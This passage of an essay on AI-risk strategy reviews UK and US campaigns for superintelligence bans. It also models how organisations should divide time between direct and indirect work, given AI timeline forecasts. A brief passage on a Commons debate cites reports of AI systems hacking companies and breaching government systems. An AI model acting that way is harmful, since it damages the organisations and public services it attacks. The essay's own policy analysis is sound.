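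That letter is stronger evidence of commitment than the original statement, because its signatories asked for a ban. If all of them had signed the statement by May, about three-quarters of the campaign's supporters at Westminster had gone from calling for regulation to calling for a ban. But the government declined to support the bill, and backbenchers' bills very rarely become law without the government's support. The bill had not become law by December 2026.

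On 19 November the Welsh MP Ben Lake led a debate on regulating advanced AI in the House of Commons chamber. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first on the subject there. In remarks beforehand, Lake cited reports of AI systems hacking companies and breaching government systems, along with a warning from an engineer who had recently left Anthropic. Such a debate can put pressure on ministers but doesn't change the law. Lake's reasons also suggest that by then events were helping ControlAI persuade politicians.

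In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that their bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison. Out-Law thought such a bill was unlikely to succeed because it contradicted the policy of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. By December, Congress had passed neither this bill nor a milder one to regulate the most advanced AI.

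Existing laws came about in other ways. California passed one in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is far short of extinction. The EU's AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute and others lobbied over, also puts duties on the makers of powerful models. Both laws are in force, but neither would stop a company from building superintelligence. Campaigners who used moderate language have therefore helped to produce weak laws, while those who spoke candidly have won support for strong ones that no legislature has passed.

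If ControlAI has influenced British law so far, it was most likely through a cybersecurity bill. In March 2026 Sobel and MPs from three parties proposed an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In October the government added its own clause to the bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the government's clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

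The timing suggests that ControlAI may have influenced ministers, and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had said in September it was considering narrower measures than a ban. But the recent attacks by AI systems gave ministers an obvious reason to act, whatever ControlAI did. The clause would apply where an essential service, such as an energy company, depends on a developer's model. It could let officials discover that a system is dangerous, but it would not prohibit anyone from building it.

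## How much indirect work is worth doing

ControlAI does no indirect research, while most of what CSET publishes is indirect. Both could be right, because they started at different times. Work that builds an organisation's standing or trains people brings benefits years later, and only if the danger has not arrived by then, so the amount worth doing depends on how much time is left before it does.

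### Groundwork first, or the problem itself

Toby Ord argued for early groundwork in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014), but he also argued that people's nearsightedness about the future is a reason to wait. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn afterwards that another danger was larger, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Someone who waits knows more and so wastes less effort. If this were the only consideration, an hour's work would be worth more the later it was done.

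Three other effects favour doing groundwork early. Changing a movement's direction does more good the sooner it happens. A skill gained early is useful for longer, and Ord says the same of political influence. An early hour of recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of other people's work later, at least until the movement has reached everyone who is easy to persuade. Ord was less sure about a fourth effect, which favours starting direct research early because some research has to go through stages in order.

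He concluded that the field should concentrate on groundwork for about a decade and then on specific dangers. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. He especially valued money, influence and supporters, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. He also wanted some early research on the dangers themselves, partly to give the subject academic credibility.

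Ord's argument only partly supports the indirect projects at Cambridge and Oxford. It applies to gains that last with little upkeep, and contacts in government often don't, because officials change jobs and ministers lose elections. It covers a report on business schools only if the report produces a gain of this kind.

The argument also depended on when Ord made it. In a then-recent survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, the median expert gave 2040 as the year by which there was an even chance of roughly human-level AI, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. Ord inferred that most of the danger from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. The decade of groundwork he proposed ended in 2024, so even on his schedule organisations should by now be moving towards direct work.

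Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt soon added a complication in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015): nobody knows when AI will become dangerous. If it happens late, many people will have worked on the problem by then, but if it happens early, only the people already in the field can help, and each hour of their work counts for more because so few others are contributing. It can therefore make sense to prepare for AI becoming dangerous early even if that is less likely than it happening late.

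He compared AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, with AI that arrives "later", in the five decades after that. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done, so that each doubling of the work adds the same amount. The value of an extra hour on the soon problem ($S$), relative to an hour on the later one ($L$), is then

$$\frac{v_S}{v_L} = \frac{p_S}{p_L} \times \frac{n_S}{n_L} \times \frac{r_L}{r_S}.$$

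Here $p$ is the probability of each scenario, $n$ is how relevant present work will be when the problem arrives, and $r$ is the total work that everyone will have done by then. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios, and their median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so an hour spent on early AI came out about three times as valuable as an hour spent on late AI, even though the researchers thought late AI more than four times as likely.

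That calculation assumes that work done now does not lead to more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second version assumes that it does, so a 1% increase in all the work done so far remains a 1% increase permanently. The last two ratios then drop out, and the amount of work each problem has already had matters instead. The median guess was that the later problem had had three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes an hour on late AI about 50% more valuable than an hour on the earlier problem. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two versions.

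The guesses came from at most eight people. In the first version, combining the lowest guess for each ratio gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. More usefully, Cotton-Barratt concludes that work aimed at late AI is a good target for indirect projects because its value comes mainly from attracting more work, whereas work aimed at early AI has to be valuable in itself.

### A two-period model

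Neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt calculated how an organisation should divide its time between direct and indirect work. A simple model can illustrate the choice, though most of its numbers are invented. Suppose an organisation has two periods of equal length, and a period spent entirely on direct work is worth 1. In the first period it gives a share $s$ of its time to indirect work. The standing, contacts and skills it gains raise its output in the second period by $k\sqrt{s}$. If $p$ is the chance that the second period comes before the danger does, the expected value of all its work is

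$$V = (1 - s) + p\,(1 + k\sqrt{s}).$$

The square root means that the first few meetings or trainees bring the largest benefit and later ones bring less. An extra hour of indirect work costs one hour of direct work now and brings $pk/(2\sqrt{s})$ hours' worth later. The best share is the one at which these are equal:

$$s^* = \left(\frac{pk}{2}\right)^2.$$

If $k$ is 1.5, an organisation that did only indirect work in the first period would be two and a half times as productive in the second. The best share of indirect work is then 36% if $p$ is 0.8 and about 5% if $p$ is 0.3. The share falls steeply because it depends on the square of $p$.

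In this model, the gain from doing the best amount of indirect work equals $s^*$. Doing that amount raises the total from 1.8 to 2.16 at $p = 0.8$, but only from 1.30 to 1.35 at $p = 0.3$. So when time is short, an organisation that does no indirect work loses very little. If an organisation spends 36% of its time on indirect work when $p$ is really 0.3, its total is 1.21, which is less than the 1.30 it would get by doing none.

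The model needs at least two corrections. Indirect work may reduce the danger a little by itself, so let each unit of it have a direct value $a$. It may also do harm through dilution, by making people less sure what the organisation is for, so let each unit have a cost $d$. The best share becomes

$$s^* = \left(\frac{pk}{2(1 - a + d)}\right)^2.$$

| Direct value $a$ | Dilution cost $d$ | Best share at $p = 0.8$ | Best share at $p = 0.3$ |
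| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 36% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 64% | 9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 23% | 3% |

If indirect projects are a quarter as good as direct work, the best share of effort to spend on them nearly doubles. This is a reason to pick subjects close to the main dangers, as CSET did with chips, even when the aim is mostly to gain standing.

Because the model assumes that the benefit of indirect work rises with the square root of the time spent, the first minute is extremely productive and the best share of indirect work is always above zero. If the benefit instead rose in proportion to the time spent, it would be best to do only indirect work if $pk$ is more than 1, and none otherwise. Nobody knows the true shape of this relationship, and it probably differs between activities. The first introduction may matter most when meeting officials, while a week of training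 may teach almost nothing.

### Which numbers anyone knows

An organisation can find $s$ from its timesheets and estimate $a$ fairly well by asking who used the findings and for what. It can take $p$ from published forecasts, though these disagree, but it mostly has to guess the other two numbers.

GovAI's survey of its alumni gives a rough idea of $k$ for training. If each period is a year, a three-month fellowship takes a quarter of it, and the average respondent thought the fellowship would increase their impact by 50%. Since the square root of a quarter is a half, $k$ would be 1. That is probably too high for most organisations, even if the alumni judged correctly, because experienced staff have less to learn and the figure leaves out supervisors' time. With $k = 1$, the best share is 16% at $p = 0.8$ and about 2% at $p = 0.3$.

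There is not even a survey on credibility with officials. No one has measured $d$ either, although an organisation could measure part of it cheaply. It could send half of a group of officials an annual report that includes the indirect projects and the other half one without them. Then it could ask both halves what the organisation works on and whether they would consult it about a pandemic.

The model should also account for Ord's point about nearsightedness. If people will know enough by the second period to do direct work twice as well, everything in that period is worth twice as much, and the best share for indirect work quadruples, from 5% to 20% at $p = 0.3$. This mattered a lot in 2014, when the AI systems that worried people did not exist. It matters less now because researchers can test systems not far removed from the dangerous ones, and because people learn less during a short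 wait than a long one.

### How long is left for AI

Some of the shortest AI timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes scenarios of AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that companies do not deliberately slow down. The main evidence for them was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to.

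Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is nearly as worried. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought an explosive acceleration in which AI improves AI was more than 50% likely within three years. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind thought it 10–20% likely in the same period, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

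The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports later forecasts from a much larger panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, said 2047.

The model can incorporate these forecasts if its first period is the next three years and the arrival of such AI marks the end of useful preparation. Preparation would stop being useful even if the AI turned out to be safe, because the researchers would then have little left to achieve in the second period.

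| Forecast | Chance of having three years, $p$ | Best share if $k = 1.5$ | Best share if $k = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano, if one in three applied every year | 0.3 | 5% | 2% |
| Kokotajlo | Under 0.5 | Under 14% | Under 6% |
| Erdil | 0.8–0.9 | 36–46% | 16–20% |
| Expert panel | Over 0.8 | Over 36% | Over 16% |

Christiano gave no three-year figure, so the first row extends his estimate in a way he might reject. The panel's row is a lower limit because its numbers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

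There are reasons to distrust both ends of the table. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. AI that excels at research may still lack data on other kinds of work. Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls that AI made them up to twelve times faster, but part of the company's speed may come from extra computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if the speedup were even sevenfold, Anthropic would do better to dismiss 98% of its researchers than to give up its best models. By Tadepalli's calculation, a survey of OpenAI researchers implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

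The long forecasts have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report. Its definition of AGI is also demanding, because the AI must beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly every kind of desk work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it does.

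An organisation that can't decide between the forecasts can use their average, because $V$ rises linearly with $p$. If 0.3 and 0.8 seem equally plausible, $p$ is 0.55 and the best share is 17%. Whichever forecast proves right, this loses about 0.035 compared with the ideal share, whereas betting on the wrong forecast loses 0.14. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, recommends the same kind of hedge, arguing that a plan is bad if it needs the crisis to come after 2027 or if it fails when the crisis comes late. Ord also favours a balanced portfolio, but he agreed in an interview with Robert Wiblin that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected.

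In the model, wrongly expecting a long wait is proportionally the worse mistake. An organisation that makes it could have achieved 12% more, compared with 7% more for one that wrongly expects a short wait. A more elaborate model of how funders should spend their money has the same imbalance. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) found that a funder nearly certain of medium timelines gains 40% by switching to short ones, while the opposite switch gains 20%. Earlier that year, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a philanthropist who buys both research and influence in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%.

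A value of $p$ between 0.5 and 0.6 seems reasonable for an organisation concerned mainly with AI. That gives a best share of 14–20% if $k$ is 1.5, and 6–9% if $k$ is 1. These shares are far below what the same organisation could have justified in 2014. If governments or companies slowed development, $p$ would rise, and so would the shares. An organisation campaigning for a slowdown is therefore also trying to give everyone's indirect work more time to become useful.

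### Nuclear and biological risk

Nuclear war, unlike some dangers, has no expected date. If its yearly chance were a steady 1%, an invented figure, an organisation working on nuclear weapons would have a 97% chance of getting through three years, and the best share of indirect work would be 53% with $k = 1.5$. Certainty of having a second period would raise that share only to 56%. On these assumptions, spending years getting to know defence officials is a much better investment for this organisation than similar work would be for one working on AI.

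Engineered pandemics probably fall in between, because the danger is likely to grow as biology and AI make pathogens easier to design. Forecasts can help here too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 exercise in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. That is some reason to consult either group about the next few years, but it does not show that anyone can forecast a catastrophe that has never happened.

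These organisations also can't ignore AI. A nuclear specialist who agrees with Kokotajlo should not use 0.97, because AI that outperforms every human expert would disrupt the second period of a career in arms control too.

### Specialists or mixed organisations

The best share of indirect work for the field need not be the best share for each organisation. If the field should spend 36% of its time on indirect work, every organisation could spend 36% of its time that way, or about a third of them could do only indirect work while the rest do none.

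A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that people's abilities favour specialisation. An excellent AI researcher should do research, and a gifted recruiter should recruit. This holds even if one person is better at everything. Suppose Ana can produce ten units of research or four useful contacts in a year, and Ben can produce three of either. If both split their time equally, they produce 6.5 units of research and 3.5 contacts. If Ben only makes contacts and Ana spends an eighth of the year helping him, they still make 3.5 contacts but produce 8.75 units of research.

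Setup time supports the same conclusion. Before an organisation gains anything from work on a new subject, it has to learn the vocabulary, find the right people and perhaps hire new staff. Suppose this takes 10% of the first period. At $p = 0.8$ the gain from indirect work is 0.36, so the setup is worthwhile. At $p = 0.3$ the gain is only 0.05, and the organisation should do no indirect work. If ten organisations each go through the setup, together they use as much time as one organisation has in the whole first period, while a single specialist goes through it only once. CSET could afford its own translators and data scientists, but a group with three people working on Parliament could not.

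Specialists are also easier to fund because donors can tell from their publications what the next donation will fund. This avoids the funding trap that Bostrom described at the Future of Humanity Institute.

All of this depends on whether one organisation can use the credibility that another has earned. With 100 equal organisations, $p = 0.8$ and $k = 1.5$, the average value is 2.16 if each spends 36% of the first period on indirect work. If 36 of them do only indirect work and the other 64 do none, the average is still 2.16, provided that all 100 benefit from the credibility the 36 earn. If only those 36 benefit, the average falls to 1.87, hardly more than the 1.8 they would all achieve with no indirect work.

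Credibility does carry over in some cases. ControlAI, for example, gained some by citing a warning from scientists. METR is a more recent example. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their research was moving, but many people changed their forecasts only after METR, an outside organisation, had looked into it. Mowshowitz asks, with some exasperation, why they needed METR's staff to confirm what the companies had said.

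In both examples, authorities on AI endorsed claims about AI. A centre known for its work on biodiversity probably could not vouch for someone else's warning about superintelligence. An organisation can more easily provide introductions outside its field. A think tank that has advised a ministry on floods can probably get a colleague a meeting about engineered viruses, but the colleague still has to make a convincing case.

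Organisations also share a reputation. Many of them have the same funders, and reporters and officials may treat them as one movement, in which case other organisations bear part of the harm from dilution. Suppose $d$ is 0.5 but an organisation bears only 0.1 of it. At $p = 0.8$ it will choose to spend 30% of its time on indirect work, when 16% would be best for the field. An organisation can also do too little indirect work. If half of the increase in output goes to other organisations, one that considers only its own half will choose 9% instead of 36%. A funder that supports several organisations is better placed to correct both mistakes than any one of them. Open Philanthropy, for instance, has given money to the Future of Humanity Institute, CSET and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

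The "purists" whom Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the field needed may also damage its credibility. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that people who prepare loudly for early AI may look silly if it doesn't arrive on schedule, which could make it harder to get attention for AI that arrives later. He suggested separate efforts for the two scenarios. Separate organisations limit the damage, because if ControlAI's warnings turn out to be premature, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience can still talk to the Cabinet Office about pandemics. But this works only if officials see the two as unconnected, in which case neither gains credibility from the other. A think tank that publicly endorses a campaign gives it credibility but shares any embarrassment, whereas privately introducing the campaigners to one official is less risky but also less helpful.

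Forecasts of short AI timelines make borrowing a reputation more attractive than building one. A new organisation that expects to have two or three years can't spend them earning a reputation with side projects, but it can ask for help from people who already have one. The same forecasts are a reason for CSET and other organisations that spent years gaining officials' trust to start using it.
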